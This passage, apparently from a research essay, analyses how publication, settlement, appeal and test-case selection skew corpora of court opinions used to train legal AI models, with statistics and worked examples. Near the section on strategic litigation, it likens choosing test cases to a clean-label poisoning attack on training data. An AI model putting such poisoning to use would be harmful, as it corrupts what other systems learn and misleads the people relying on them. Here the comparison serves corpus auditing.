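| Plaintiff's win rate | 9 of 70 (13%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

The cases on LEXIS were bigger and more complicated, and more of them involved the newer law on age discrimination. Machine operators and similar manual workers made up a third of the plaintiffs in cases without an opinion and a sixth in cases with one. A model that learned about workplace discrimination from these opinions would be trained on too many managers with age claims and too few factory workers with race claims.

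These numbers also give a rough idea of how inclusion depended on the result. Combining the two samples in the proportions 20% and 80% suggests that LEXIS had an opinion from about 11% of the settled cases, 33% of the cases the defendant won, and 68% of the cases the plaintiff won. Plaintiffs would then have won about 7% of all decided cases, compared with 13% of those on LEXIS. By this estimate, a case the plaintiff won was about twice as likely to be on LEXIS as one the defendant won, which matches the r(x) of 2 in the example of the publisher who printed only half of the findings of no liability.

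But this ratio depends on a single victory for a plaintiff in the sample without opinions. Two more such victories would have reduced the 68% to about 41%. Siegelman and Donohue report that a difference in win rates this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The ratio also compares all plaintiffs' wins with all defendants' wins, not cases with the same facts, so it does not establish that judges prefer to publish plaintiffs' victories. Plaintiffs may win more often in big cases, which also generate more opinions.

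There is evidence of the opposite tendency in rulings within a case. Siegelman and Donohue cite two studies by Franklin (1980 and 1981), which found that trial judges publish more often when they dismiss a claim or grant summary judgment than when they refuse to. A ruling that ends a case seems more worth explaining than one that lets it continue. Readers of published rulings therefore see too many failed claims and too few that survived, even if plaintiffs who won at trial are over-represented. The direction of the distortion may depend on whether a developer trains a model on final results or on rulings about motions.

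Reinert's *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions* (2019) examined rulings on motions to dismiss, which judges decide without testing the plaintiff's allegations. It found that Westlaw and LEXIS over-represent certain districts and certain types of decision and case. These rulings matter for learning norms because they state which conduct would be unlawful if it happened. If the databases contain too many dismissals of one type of claim, a model could conclude that the law tolerates conduct that judges in other cases found serious enough to go to trial.

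Publication rates also vary widely by location. Siegelman and Donohue checked samples of discrimination cases from seven districts and found an opinion on LEXIS for 30% of the cases in the New York court but for fewer than 6% in Dallas, Atlanta and New Orleans. Jerome Culp had earlier used LEXIS to argue that discrimination suits were once concentrated in the South and had spread to the rest of the country. Siegelman and Donohue found that the South's share of all discrimination suits was higher than its share of published ones, and had fallen much more slowly.

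Published opinions also made plaintiffs seem to win more often than they did. A 1983 study of race and sex discrimination cases with written opinions found that 53% favoured the plaintiff. Siegelman and Donohue put the win rate across all employment discrimination cases in the trial courts closer to 20%. A model that learned from the same opinions would probably overestimate plaintiffs' chances too.

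*Mapping the Iceberg* (Boyd, Kim and Schlanger, 2020) examined litigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. It compared what a researcher would see in published opinions, in everything on Westlaw or Lexis, and in the dockets on PACER. The number of visible cases and motions varied greatly between these sources. The choice of source could also change a study's findings about how often litigants succeed and whether judges appointed by presidents of different parties behave differently. Adding unpublished opinions from a commercial database to a corpus therefore does not make it equivalent to the dockets.

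### Whose appeals and whose judgments

Brown and colleagues examined more than 400,000 federal appeals from 2008 to 2018 and calculated how often different kinds of appeal led to a published opinion.

| Kind of appeal | Published |
|---|---|
| Environmental cases | 59% |
| Civil cases that the United States brought as plaintiff | 37.9% |
| All civil cases | 17.4% |
| Immigration cases | 6.3% |
| Prison conditions | 6.1% |
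| Prisoners' challenges to their detention (habeas corpus) | 4.7% |
| Prisoners' civil rights cases | 3.5% |
| Appeals by people without a lawyer | 2.1% |

An environmental appeal was nearly ten times as likely to lead to a published opinion as an appeal about prison conditions. People with lawyers were more than twelve times as likely to get a published opinion as people without lawyers. Relative to how often each question reaches the courts of appeals, a corpus of published opinions therefore contains much less about guards' duties to prisoners than about companies' duties to the environment.

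Part of the difference is procedural. Many prisoners need the court's permission to appeal, and judges almost never publish a refusal. Excluding these refusals raises the publication rate for habeas corpus cases from 4.7% to 12.3%, but the rate for people without a lawyer rises only from 2.1% to 2.8%. Brown and colleagues do not claim that judges publish less because the appellant has no lawyer. Such appeals may often be weak, or may present a good claim so badly that the judges have little to discuss. A model can't distinguish these possibilities because it has only a small number of opinions.

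The judges on the panel also appear to affect what gets published. Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2020), in *The Problem of Data Bias in the Pool of Published U.S. Appellate Court Opinions*, analysed the text of more than 150,000 opinions from 1970 to 2010 and found strong evidence that the kinds of case published varied with the judges' party affiliations.

In an invented example, two panels each decide 100 similar cases and rule for the plaintiff in 50. The first panel publishes 20 of its rulings for plaintiffs and 10 of its rulings for defendants, and the second does the reverse. In the published opinions, plaintiffs win 67% of the time before the first panel and 33% before the second, even though both panels ruled for plaintiffs half the time. A model that learned from these opinions would predict different outcomes for the same facts depending on the panel, and would overstate how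 much the judges disagree about the law.

*Judicial Dark Matter* (Varsava, Livermore and colleagues, 2024) looked for missing decisions by examining who sat on the panels in reported ones. Federal appeals usually go to three judges. In a court of three women and seven men, 17.5% of randomly chosen panels would include exactly two women. If the share among reported decisions is well below that, either the court doesn't form its panels at random or some panels' decisions go unreported more often. The study found that reported decisions from 2001 to 2017 had fewer panels with two women than expected, and that female judges took part in fewer reported decisions on average than male judges.

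They conclude that unreported decisions are the most likely explanation, but they studied only reported decisions, so they could not observe the missing ones directly. If they are right, a corpus of reported decisions underrepresents female judges' views of the law relative to their numbers on the bench. This would change what a model learns only if those judges decide or explain cases differently from male judges, which the count of panels does not measure.

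### Matching dockets to a corpus

A developer cannot learn from these studies what is missing from a particular corpus. Collections differ in which courts they cover and whether they include unpublished opinions, and a developer may have removed short documents or duplicates. But the developer can measure the omissions by repeating Siegelman and Donohue's method with a random sample.

The sample should come from a list of dockets compiled independently of the corpus. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, provides a database of federal cases that can serve as this list. The database contains only basic information about each case, such as the type of suit, but this is enough to draw a sample.

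A developer also has to choose between sampling all filed cases and sampling only those in which a judge ruled on something. Siegelman and Donohue chose all filed cases because they wanted to know how well opinions represent disputes in general. When they counted only cases that needed some court action, the publication rate for civil cases was 1.25 to 3 times as high, depending on the district. The broader sample shows the combined effect of settlement and publication, while the narrower one comes closer to isolating what judges leave out.

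The next step is to search the corpus for each docket number, which works better than searching by keyword. Siegelman and Donohue's broad LEXIS search for discrimination cases returned 3,058 cases from the Chicago court, but only 867 matched a docket on their list. Many of the others only mentioned discrimination law or concerned something else, such as price discrimination. Docket searches can still miss opinions because courts write the numbers in different formats and sometimes change the format. Checking some of the apparent non-matches by hand will show how many opinions the search missed. One case can also produce several opinions, so the developer should count cases and opinions separately.

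A modest sample is enough to estimate the overall rate. Siegelman and Donohue also searched for opinions from a random sample of 179 dockets and found them for 39 (22%), close to the 20% from the full list. The sample's margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

For each sampled case, whether or not it is in the corpus, the developer then records the subject, the parties, whether they had lawyers, the main facts and the result. The share of each kind of case that appears in the corpus is an estimate of the probability that a filed case of that kind will be included. The docket alone rarely gives enough of the facts, so someone has to read the complaint and any evidence in the file. This is slow, and PACER charges for many of the documents.

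Measuring whether inclusion depends on the result takes a larger sample. Suppose a developer samples 400 decided cases with broadly similar facts, and plaintiffs won 40 of them. If the corpus contains 16 of those 40 cases and 72 of the other 360, the inclusion probabilities are 40% for wins and 20% for losses, so r(x) is about 2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.1. If the official data record who won, the developer can instead sample 200 wins and 200 losses, which narrows the interval to about 1.4 to 2.8. Before using the results to reweight the corpus, the developer would need a sample like this for every kind of case in which the direction of the bias might differ.

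Matching can also reveal kinds of case that are missing or nearly missing from the corpus. If none of 50 sampled eviction cases is in the corpus, the true inclusion probability could still be as high as about 6%, but the developer knows that the model will have few or no evictions to learn from. Searching the corpus alone would not show whether evictions are rare in court or only rare in opinions.

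### Do unpublished decisions add anything?

Defenders of selective publication would reply that little of value is missing. If unpublished decisions only apply settled law, the published opinions already contain that law, and training a model on thousands of repetitions would add nothing.

For learning new doctrine, this is largely correct. Judges are supposed to publish the decisions that change or clarify a rule, and only published decisions bind later courts. But *Jones v. Gelb* shows that an unpublished decision can also be legally novel. Siegelman and Donohue cite other evidence that publication is an imperfect guide to importance. A 1989 study by Olson found no relationship between whether a case's lawyers thought it raised broader legal issues and whether it produced a published opinion. Songer's 1988 study of trial court decisions found that higher courts reversed unpublished decisions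 surprisingly often, only slightly less than published ones. If unpublished decisions just applied settled law, higher courts should seldom have found mistakes in them.

The reply is wrong if the goal is to learn how a norm applies to ordinary facts. In the shop example from the first section, courts decided 290 cases, 200 of them close. If judges published half of the close cases and a tenth of the clear ones, the corpus would contain 100 close cases and nine clear ones. Only two of those nine would involve a clearly careless owner. Close cases would make up 92% of the corpus, compared with 69% of the decisions and 10% of the incidents. A model could learn from the close cases how judges weigh a spill left for 18 minutes against one left for 22, but it would have almost no examples of a judge finding that two hours is obviously too long.

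From a rule stated in a published opinion, a model may learn that two hours is too long, but not how often judges find the question easy. If, as the defenders argue, nearly all unpublished decisions are easy applications of settled law, then most appeals are easy, and a corpus without those decisions doesn't show this.

Adding unpublished decisions would therefore help a model judge how often the law is settled, but the model may learn less from their texts than their number suggests. U.S. Courts classifies about 94% of the unpublished decisions in 2025 as giving reasons. However, Brown and colleagues observe that most unpublished opinions summarise the facts and reasoning only briefly, and that some consist of a single sentence announcing the result. In the Eighth Circuit, more than half of all decisions in 2025 were unpublished and gave no reasons. To learn from such a decision how the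 norm applied to the facts, a model would also need the trial judge's ruling or the parties' written arguments.

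## Allowing for appeals and chosen test cases

An appeal court sees only the cases that a losing party chose to appeal. Some higher courts then choose which of those cases to hear, and campaigning groups pick disputes for the precedent they might set. These choices shape any corpus that contains a lot of appellate law. They also shape the law itself, because judges write rules for everyone based on the few cases in front of them.

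### Who appeals

A party that won at trial rarely has anything to appeal, and a party that settled has usually given up the right to appeal. The loser weighs the chance and value of a reversal against legal fees and delay. U.S. Courts puts the median wait for an appeal decision at about ten months. Repeat players such as insurers may appeal even a small judgment because the ruling could affect their later cases, and prisoners may appeal even when they are unlikely to win.

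Litigants filed 41,824 appeals in the federal courts of appeals in the year to September 2025. Of these, 22,812 were civil appeals from the federal trial courts, or about one for every 18 civil cases that ended in those courts that year. Personal injury suits between citizens of different states led to about one appeal for every 300 cases that ended, while prisoners' petitions accounted for 37% of the civil appeals.

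Many appeals end without a decision on the merits. Of the 40,411 that ended that year, 15% failed because the appellant missed a required step, such as filing a brief. Appellants withdrew another 10%, some presumably after a settlement. The table shows how often the courts reversed in the appeals they decided.

| Kind of appeal | Decided on the merits | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil cases between private parties | 5,602 | 11.5% |
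| Civil cases involving the United States | 1,363 | 11.4% |
| Criminal cases | 6,962 | 7.5% |
| Appeals from government agencies | 2,454 | 6.2% |
| Prisoners' petitions against the federal government | 1,444 | 3.9% |
| Other prisoners' petitions | 3,237 | 4.7% |
| All appeals, including bankruptcy | 21,710 | 7.9% |

These rates are a little too low, because the official count treats a partial reversal as an affirmance. The criminal rate is also skewed by the court of appeals in Washington, D.C., which reversed in 153 of its 176 criminal appeals, while the other courts reversed in only 5.4% of theirs. The likely reason is that President Trump pardoned the people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol while many of their appeals were pending. A model that treated each reversal as a trial judge's mistake would greatly overestimate how often trial judges in Washington make mistakes.

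An affirmance is also weaker evidence about a norm than it looks, because appeal judges decide questions of law afresh but defer to the trial court on the facts. When they uphold a verdict against a shop, they may be saying only that a reasonable jury could have found the owner careless, even though they might have found him careful themselves.

Since only losers appeal, a corpus of appeals can misrepresent how often each side wins. In the shop example, courts decided 200 close cases and found for the customer in half of them. Suppose 30 of the 100 losing owners appeal, because their insurers pay, but only 10 of the 100 losing customers do. If the appeal court reverses one judgment in ten, customers win 28 of the 40 appeals (27 judgments upheld and one reversed), or 70%. The value of r(x) is about 2.4. Owners look worse in this corpus than at trial because they could afford to appeal more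 often.

Criminal appeals are even more lopsided. The Constitution's ban on double jeopardy stops prosecutors from appealing an acquittal, so none of the 192 federal acquittals in 2025 can lead to an appellate opinion on whether the verdict was right. Prosecutors can appeal some other rulings, such as one that excludes evidence. But a model that learned criminal law from appeals would have almost no examples of conduct that a jury had found lawful.

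### Courts that choose their cases

The federal courts of appeals must decide every proper appeal from a trial court's final judgment, but the Supreme Court, with few exceptions, chooses which cases to hear. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) reports that litigants filed 3,856 cases in the Supreme Court in the 2024 term. The Court heard argument in 73 cases and decided 68 argued cases, less than 2% of the number filed.

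The Court's rules limit review to cases with "compelling reasons", such as a conflict between lower courts over an important question of federal law. Around 70% of its docket involves an apparent conflict. Experienced judges have already disagreed on these questions, so the Court's opinions are an especially poor guide to how contested the law is as a whole.

The chance of review also depends on the subject. In the year to September 2025, U.S. Courts recorded the result of 2,600 petitions asking the Supreme Court to review a federal appeal decision, and the Court granted 113 of them. It granted 26 of 107 in cases from government agencies (24%), compared with 20 of 939 in criminal cases (2%). A corpus of Supreme Court opinions therefore has a much higher ratio of agency cases to criminal cases than the petitions do.

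Petitioners usually win once the Court agrees to hear them. Their long-run success rate is commonly put at about two-thirds, and it was 73% in the 2024 cases that Stiglitz tried to forecast. We can infer very little from this about the thousands of decisions that the Court leaves alone. The justices look for decisions they think are wrong, so they could reverse two-thirds of the cases they hear whether 2% or 40% of the others were wrong too. When the Court refuses a petition, it sets no precedent and expresses no view about the decision below. Under its rules, the Court rarely grants review just because a lower court misapplied a correctly stated rule, so an obvious mistake in an unimportant case will normally stand.

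Appeal courts that must hear every appeal therefore need a different correction from those that choose their cases. For both, a developer has to consider which losing parties could afford to appeal. For courts that choose, the developer also has to consider what the judges were looking for. Neither the 7.9% reversal rate nor the two-thirds figure is an estimate of how often the lower court gets the law wrong.

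### What the training collections contain

To make these corrections, a developer would first need to know how much of a corpus comes from each level of court. Large collections rarely provide this information. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best documented collections, with about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text from 35 sources. The table gives some of its main sources of decisions and court filings, with the training and validation data combined.

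| Source | Documents |
|---|---|
| Court opinions from CourtListener | 4.5 million |
| Filings from court dockets | 2.0 million |
| U.S. Board of Veterans' Appeals | 840,000 |
| Filings in the U.S. Supreme Court | 64,000 |
| National Labor Relations Board | 32,000 |
| Employees' Compensation Appeals Board | 28,000 |
| Ontario and British Columbia courts of appeal | 11,000 |
| Published immigration decisions | 2,200 |

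The collection has about 840,000 veterans' decisions, nearly one for every five court opinions, and in each a veteran is asking the government for more benefits. It has only about 2,200 immigration decisions, because the Justice Department publishes only a selection. The courts of appeals received twice that many appeals from the Board of Immigration Appeals in 2025 alone. The difference reflects what each agency puts online much more than how many people it deals with.

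*Pile of Law* does not divide its 4.5 million court opinions by level of court. The opinions come from CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. *VerbCL* (2021), a dataset of passages that opinions quote from one another, reports that CourtListener covered 406 of 423 American jurisdictions in 2019. CourtListener includes only the opinions that courts publish. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) names federal courts at every level and state supreme courts as examples of CourtListener's sources, but it names no state trial courts, where most Americans' lawsuits end.

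The Caselaw Access Project has a similar gap. Its 6,773,632 cases run from 1658 to 2020 and come from the printed volumes in Harvard Law School's library. Few state trial courts have ever had their decisions printed in such volumes, so the project mostly records what appeal courts and legal publishers thought worth printing. The pretraining collection *Common Corpus* (2025) includes all of these cases.

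A larger successor to Pile of Law includes dockets, but its coverage is still selective. According to *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), its collection has at least ten times as much content as Pile of Law, and tens of millions of its documents come from RECAP, an archive of federal court filings. RECAP relies heavily on people who buy a document from PACER and share their copy through a browser extension. A filing is more likely to be there if a lawyer, journalist or researcher thought it was worth paying for, so the records of famous cases will be much more complete than those of ordinary ones.

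Smaller collections more often report where their cases come from, and many draw heavily on higher courts. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) describes a pretraining corpus of 300,511 Czech decisions, three-quarters of them from the country's Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) uses 5,727 decisions of the New Mexico Supreme Court and 10,072 of the state's Court of Appeals, but none from trial courts. *LAMUS* (2026), which labels the role of each sentence in a legal argument, combines Texas criminal appeals with United States Supreme Court opinions and finds that their arguments differ markedly. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) is one exception, listing 34,256 decisions of Canada's Federal Court, which hears cases at first instance.

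A collection of appeal decisions can leave out most family law cases. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained models to predict where French courts would send children to live after their parents separated. He collected 10,528 appeal decisions from 2007 to 2017. French courts decide about 100,000 such cases a year, so his sample covers about 1% of them. Only about 10% of the rulings ordered shared residence. Parents who agree to share seldom have a reason to appeal, so a model trained on these rulings may underestimate how common shared residence is and overestimate how hostile separated parents are.

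Developers select cases again when they clean the text. Henderson and colleagues ran four programs for detecting toxic language on quotations from Supreme Court opinions. One quotation came from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), which struck down a ban on interracial marriage and had to describe the ban to do so. All four programs gave it a toxicity score above 50%. A quotation from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which held that black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens, scored above 50% on only one. Henderson and colleagues warn that filtering whole documents this way could remove central civil rights cases and keep *Dred Scott*. A model trained on the remaining text would lack the cases in which the courts rejected the older norm.

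Even without a filter, some cases appear in training data more often than others, because later judges quote leading cases and textbooks reprint them. Pile of Law includes about 60 casebooks, which present edited versions of the cases that law teachers consider most important. If 1,000 later opinions quote the same two sentences, those sentences will appear 1,001 times in the training data, while a routine decision appears once. Removing duplicates may not help. Henderson and colleagues list several major pretraining datasets whose developers compared whole pages to find duplicates, which would miss a short quotation inside an otherwise new opinion.

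This repetition is useful for learning doctrine, because lawyers cite the cases that still matter, but it is misleading as evidence of how often a problem arises. Removing every duplicate quotation would not make the corpus more representative of disputes, and it would lose some of the evidence about which precedents are influential.

### Choosing cases to move a rule

Strategic litigation means bringing a case to influence the law beyond the dispute itself. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), for example, lawyers challenged segregated schools as part of a wider campaign against racial segregation. In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) treat such a campaign as an attempt to choose someone else's training data.

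Their model has a high court, a lower court and a litigator. The high court decides any case with facts x according to a fixed rule, f\*(x). The lower court doesn't know that rule and has to learn one of its own, f, from the high court's past decisions. The litigator would like cases to come out according to a third rule, g. She knows how both courts work, and chooses which cases to take to the high court so as to minimise

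P(f(x) ≠ g(x)),

the share of future disputes that the lower court will decide differently from how she wants. She can't lie about the facts or influence the high court's rulings. Every precedent she creates is correct.

In the simplest version, cases lie on a line and the lower court copies the nearest precedent. In the shop example, suppose the high court would hold an owner liable for any spill left for 20 minutes or more, but an association of supermarkets would prefer a limit of 30. Before there are any precedents, the association gets the high court to rule on a 15-minute spill, which the owner wins, and a 45-minute spill, which the owner loses. The midpoint is 30 minutes, so lower courts will now excuse owners for spills of 20 to 30 minutes, although the high court would hold them liable.

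The association selected cases by their facts alone, so r(x) is 1 and the precedents contain no error. But no precedent falls between 15 and 45 minutes, so the lower court has to guess in that range. Selection on the facts preserves the decision standard only where the corpus has enough cases near it. If the high court had already held even one owner liable for a 22-minute spill, the association could not have moved the boundary past 21 minutes. The close cases that settlement tends to leave for trial therefore offer some protection against this kind of manipulation.

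Dutz and colleagues also show that a litigant can benefit from bringing a case they are certain to lose. In an invented version of their example, workers sue their employers over a new kind of overtime claim. The employers have between 0 and 100 employees, with equally many disputes at every size. The high court would exempt employers with fewer than 10 employees and hold the rest liable. There is no precedent yet, and until there is one, the lower courts always rule for the worker.

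A group of large employers wants the opposite of the high court's rule, with its members exempt and their small competitors liable. The high court will rule against the group in any case it brings. Lower courts currently go against the group's wishes in 90% of disputes. The group pays for a worker to sue a firm with five employees, and the worker loses. The only precedent now favours an employer, and since it is the nearest precedent to every other case, lower courts begin to rule for employers of all sizes. They now go against the group's wishes only in the 10% of disputes that involve small firms. If the high court's exemption had covered only the smallest 1%, the same defeat would have cut the figure from 99% to 1%.

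Two wins by workers in the high court would undo the group's victory. If a worker from a firm with 50 employees wins there, the boundary moves to 27.5, halfway between 5 and 50. A second win, against a firm with 15 employees, would move it to 10, where the high court would put it. So the group's success depends on nobody on the other side being able to pay for those two cases, which is often true when one side goes to court regularly and the other does not.

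Choosing well is harder than these examples suggest. Dutz and colleagues show that a litigator who always brings the single most helpful case can prevent herself from getting a better result later, and that sometimes every individual case makes her position worse until several have been decided. They give a procedure for finding the best set of cases from a limited pool of real disputes. They also warn that we may learn nothing about actual American courts from a model this simple. Real litigators don't know exactly how the high court will rule, and real judges read the reasons in a precedent as well as its facts. If an opinion held the five-employee firm exempt because it was small, a lower court would have little excuse for exempting a large one.

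Choosing test cases to shape precedent resembles a clean-label attack, in which an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to a program's training data to make it err. A developer assembling a corpus would have to look at where precedents are sparse and who paid for the cases on either side of those gaps, because checking each opinion for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

### When courts make rules from the cases they see

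So far we have assumed that the high court's rule is fixed and that selection affects only what others learn about it. In a common-law system, the high court also learns from the cases that reach it. If those cases are unrepresentative, the rule it announces may fit them better than it fits the society it governs, and a model that learns the rule perfectly will reproduce that poor fit.

*Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, argues that a vivid case can make a judge believe that other cases are like it. This challenges the common praise of judge-made law for growing out of real disputes, which are supposed to keep judges in touch with practical consequences. A court that has just heard about a customer who broke her hip on a two-hour-old spill may announce a strict duty of inspection with her in mind, although the duty will mostly apply to shops where somebody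 mops up within minutes. A legislature can ask how common each situation is, though it often doesn't.

Gillian Hadfield's *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992) identifies a problem that would remain even if judges had no such weakness. People who comply with a rule mostly stay out of court, so judges learn about the rule's effects from people who don't comply, and the two groups may differ.

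A numerical example shows how this could mislead a careful court. A rule requires 100 shops to inspect their floors every 20 minutes, which prevents $20 worth of injuries per shop each day. Inspection costs $5 a day in 80 of the shops and $50 in the other 20, which have only one employee on duty. The 80 comply, but the 20 find it cheaper to pay for the occasional accident. If all 100 complied, the rule would cost $1,400 a day and prevent $2,000 worth of injuries. But every shop the court sees would have to spend $50 to save $20. A court that wanted the rule to do more good than harm might relax it for everybody, when it should have made an exception for the 20.

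The order in which cases arrive also affects the law. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) models judges who must discover the right doctrine one dispute at a time, when a small change in the facts can have complicated legal consequences. The resulting law is path-dependent, meaning that it depends partly on which cases came first. Federal practice strengthens this effect, because the first published decision on a question generally binds later panels of the same court of appeals. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 decisions from 2025 in which a federal court of appeals acknowledged a conflict with another on a key issue, 28 of them in criminal law. Differences between the judges probably explain many of these conflicts, but some may have arisen because the courts first considered the question in different cases.

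Such errors need not disappear as more cases come in. In *Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law*, Hartline, Linna and colleagues (2022) treat the whole legal system as a learning algorithm and ask whether it learns efficiently. They find that when going to court costs too much relative to what the parties could gain, people bring too few cases, and inaccurate outcomes persist in the disputes that settle.

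When claims are small, a mistaken belief about the law can go uncorrected. Suppose everyone believes, based on an old precedent, that customers can't recover for injuries from spills less than 20 minutes old, but a court today would set the limit at 10 minutes. A customer with a $5,000 injury from a spill 15 minutes old won't spend $15,000 on a trial to test the rule, so she accepts little or nothing. The next customer relies on the same precedent and does the same. A decision would help all the later customers, but none of them contributes to the cost of getting one. Because no one litigates the question, another twenty years of opinions would not correct the mistake.

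Hartline and colleagues find that the inaccuracy disappears over time if the system can compel people to litigate or give them enough incentive to do so. Somebody could, for example, subsidise test cases on questions that nobody can afford to litigate. This would still be strategic litigation, but the sponsor would choose cases to fill gaps in the case law rather than exploit them.

### Does litigation weed out bad rules?

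A more optimistic theory of selection is that litigation tends to improve the law, whether or not judges intend it to. Paul Rubin and George Priest argued this separately in 1977, seven years before Priest's article with Klein. Both were interested in efficiency, so a bad rule here means one that wastes resources, for example by making shops spend $50 to prevent $20 of harm.

Priest's version assumes that bad rules cost the parties more than good ones do. Disputes under bad rules therefore have more at stake and are more likely to go to court, where a judge may change the rule. Good rules attract fewer challenges and last longer, so the law would become mostly good even if judges chose rules at random.

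To see how, imagine that a bad rule has a 20% chance of being challenged each year and a good one a 5% chance, and that the judge in each challenge picks one of the two rules by tossing a coin. A bad rule then has a 10% chance per year of giving way to a good one, and a good rule has a 2.5% chance of giving way to a bad one. In the long run, the good rule is in force for

10 / (10 + 2.5) = 80%

of the time.

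Rubin's version depends on which side expects to face the same rule again. If both sides expect many similar disputes, as a manufacturer and its insurer might, they have a reason to keep litigating a wasteful rule until it changes. If only one side does, the law drifts towards that side's interests. If neither does, nobody has a reason to spend money on improving the rule, so it stays as it is. The customer who falls in a supermarket will probably never sue a supermarket again, but the supermarket can expect more such claims, so Rubin's version predicts that the law in cases like hers will drift towards the supermarket's interests.

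If supermarkets challenge the rule that favours customers 20% of the time and customers challenge the rule that favours supermarkets 5% of the time, then by the same arithmetic supermarkets will get the rule they want 80% of the time, however wasteful it is. Priest's mechanism also works only if a bad rule harms people who have enough at stake to sue. A rule that costs a million people $50 each may be very wasteful and still go unchallenged, which is the situation Hartline and colleagues describe. Strict precedent also slows the process, because a judge who feels bound by the old rule won't choose between the rules at random, as the arithmetic assumes.

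Where the optimistic theory does hold, counting decisions can mislead anyone trying to learn the law. In the coin example, the good rule is in force 80% of the time, but half of the decisions adopt the bad one, since each challenge is equally likely to end either way. The evidence for the good rule is the long period in which nobody challenged it, which adds no opinions to the corpus. A model that pooled every decision would treat the courts as evenly divided. It would need the date of each decision, and the later case that overruled it, to learn what the law had been for most of that time.

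## Working out what a trained model infers

Three simple learning programs, worked through on paper, show how the 290 decided cases from the shop example can be good evidence for one thing and poor evidence for another. The first program looks for the line between liability and no liability, the second estimates how often owners are liable, and the third judges each new case by the most similar old ones. A language model has to do some version of all three. It also reads the judges' reasons, which can help it but can also mislead it in new ways.

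### Three learners, one set of cases

Suppose the close cases are spread evenly across spills of 15 to 25 minutes, and the chance of liability rises steadily from zero to one over that range. The decision standard is then 20 minutes. A classifier that models this steady rise can use the 200 close cases to estimate the standard to within about 35 seconds either way. With a random sample of 290 incidents, only 29 of which are close, the margin would be about 90 seconds.

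The classifier does well because selection in this example depends only on the facts. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) describes this as a much easier form of selection bias to handle. Trained on the cases from the publisher who prints only half of the findings of no liability, the classifier would place the standard at about 18 minutes and 20 seconds. Courts find liability only a third of the time at that point, but half of the published findings there are of liability.

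A program that estimates base rates just counts, so it gives 41% instead of 25%. The same error affects answers about a particular incident if the question leaves out some of the facts. Suppose an owner tells a chatbot that a customer fell despite a warning sign, and asks whether she is liable. In the table, owners had put out a sign in 80% of the clearly careful incidents, 50% of the close ones (whichever way a court would decide them) and 10% of the clearly careless ones.

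| Incidents with a warning sign | In the population | Liable | Among decided cases | Found liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly careful | 5,600 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Close | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| Clearly careless | 200 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 6,300 | 450 (7%) | 158 | 52 (33%) |

A program that knew only about the sign would put the owner's chance of being liable at 33%, when it is really 7%. The classifier learned the standard almost perfectly from the same cases. But whether a dispute reached a decision depended on facts that the owner didn't mention, and the program assumes those facts match the typical litigated case. People who ask for advice rarely describe everything a court would want to know, so this may be the most common way that selection on the facts does harm.

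A nearest-neighbour learner finds the old cases most similar to a new one and reports how they ended. It has only 20 clearly careless cases. If the 290 cases divide evenly among five hazards, such as spills, loose mats and broken steps, four of the clearly careless cases are about mats. Suppose the learner uses the ten most similar cases to judge an owner who ignored a badly torn mat for a month. It finds those four and uses six close cases for the rest. If it can't tell which close cases lean towards liability, about three of the six will have ended in liability, and it will estimate the chance of liability at 70% instead of 100%. A random sample of 290 incidents would contain about 12 clearly careless mat cases, enough to supply all ten.

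So the same corpus makes the base-rate program too harsh on owners in general and the nearest-neighbour learner too lenient on the worst owners. Clearly careful owners fare better with the nearest-neighbour learner, because the corpus has about 14 cases like theirs for each hazard.

Real forecasting programs rely heavily on this kind of comparison. In Lera and colleagues' program for forecasting civil cases, the five most important inputs all recorded how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases. The program used the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases. Its predictions of a win for the plaintiff were right 77% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win. Plaintiffs' wins were the rarest of the three outcomes in the sample, which may be one reason it missed so many.

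### Are hard cases good teachers?

The classifier's success suggests that a corpus full of close cases could be an advantage. Suppose the standard could be anywhere from 0 to 60 minutes and courts never made mistakes. Someone who could choose which cases a court decided would start with a 30-minute spill, and each ruling would halve the remaining range. Six rulings would locate the standard to within a minute. With spills of random length, the same precision would take about 120 rulings. Settlement removes many of the cases far from the standard, even though litigants aren't deliberately searching for it.

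Opinions also contain more than an outcome. A judge deciding whether 18 minutes was too long will usually begin with what nobody disputes, for example that an owner must take reasonable care but doesn't have to pay for every fall, and isn't liable for a spill she had no chance to notice. The three programs would miss all this because they use only the facts and the result. A language model can learn these settled points even when the case is about something else in the rule that is still disputed. This is probably the best reason to expect that a model trained on selected cases will still learn most of the law.

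The argument assumes that the outcome of a hard case is informative, but outcomes in close cases are the most likely to depend on the judge or on how a witness came across. If the chance of liability rose only from 40% to 60% between 15 and 25 minutes, the same 200 close cases would place the midpoint to within about three and a half minutes either way, which is not much better than knowing it lies in the ten-minute range.

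Real disputes also differ in more than one respect. If the acceptable delay depends on five kinds of hazard, four sizes of shop and two kinds of weather, there are 40 standards to learn and only five close cases for each. Even with the original steady rise, each standard would have a margin of more than three and a half minutes. A program can do better by assuming that the standards are related, for instance that big shops should always respond faster than small ones. But it needs a basis for that assumption, and five cases of each kind are too few to check it.

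The restated rules have gaps too. They describe what the law requires, usually in general terms, and seldom what shops normally do. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) also points out that judges cite precedents that support their conclusion, so an opinion probably omits some precedents the losing side relied on. A model given only the opinion may therefore infer a more one-sided rule than the lawyers in the case did.

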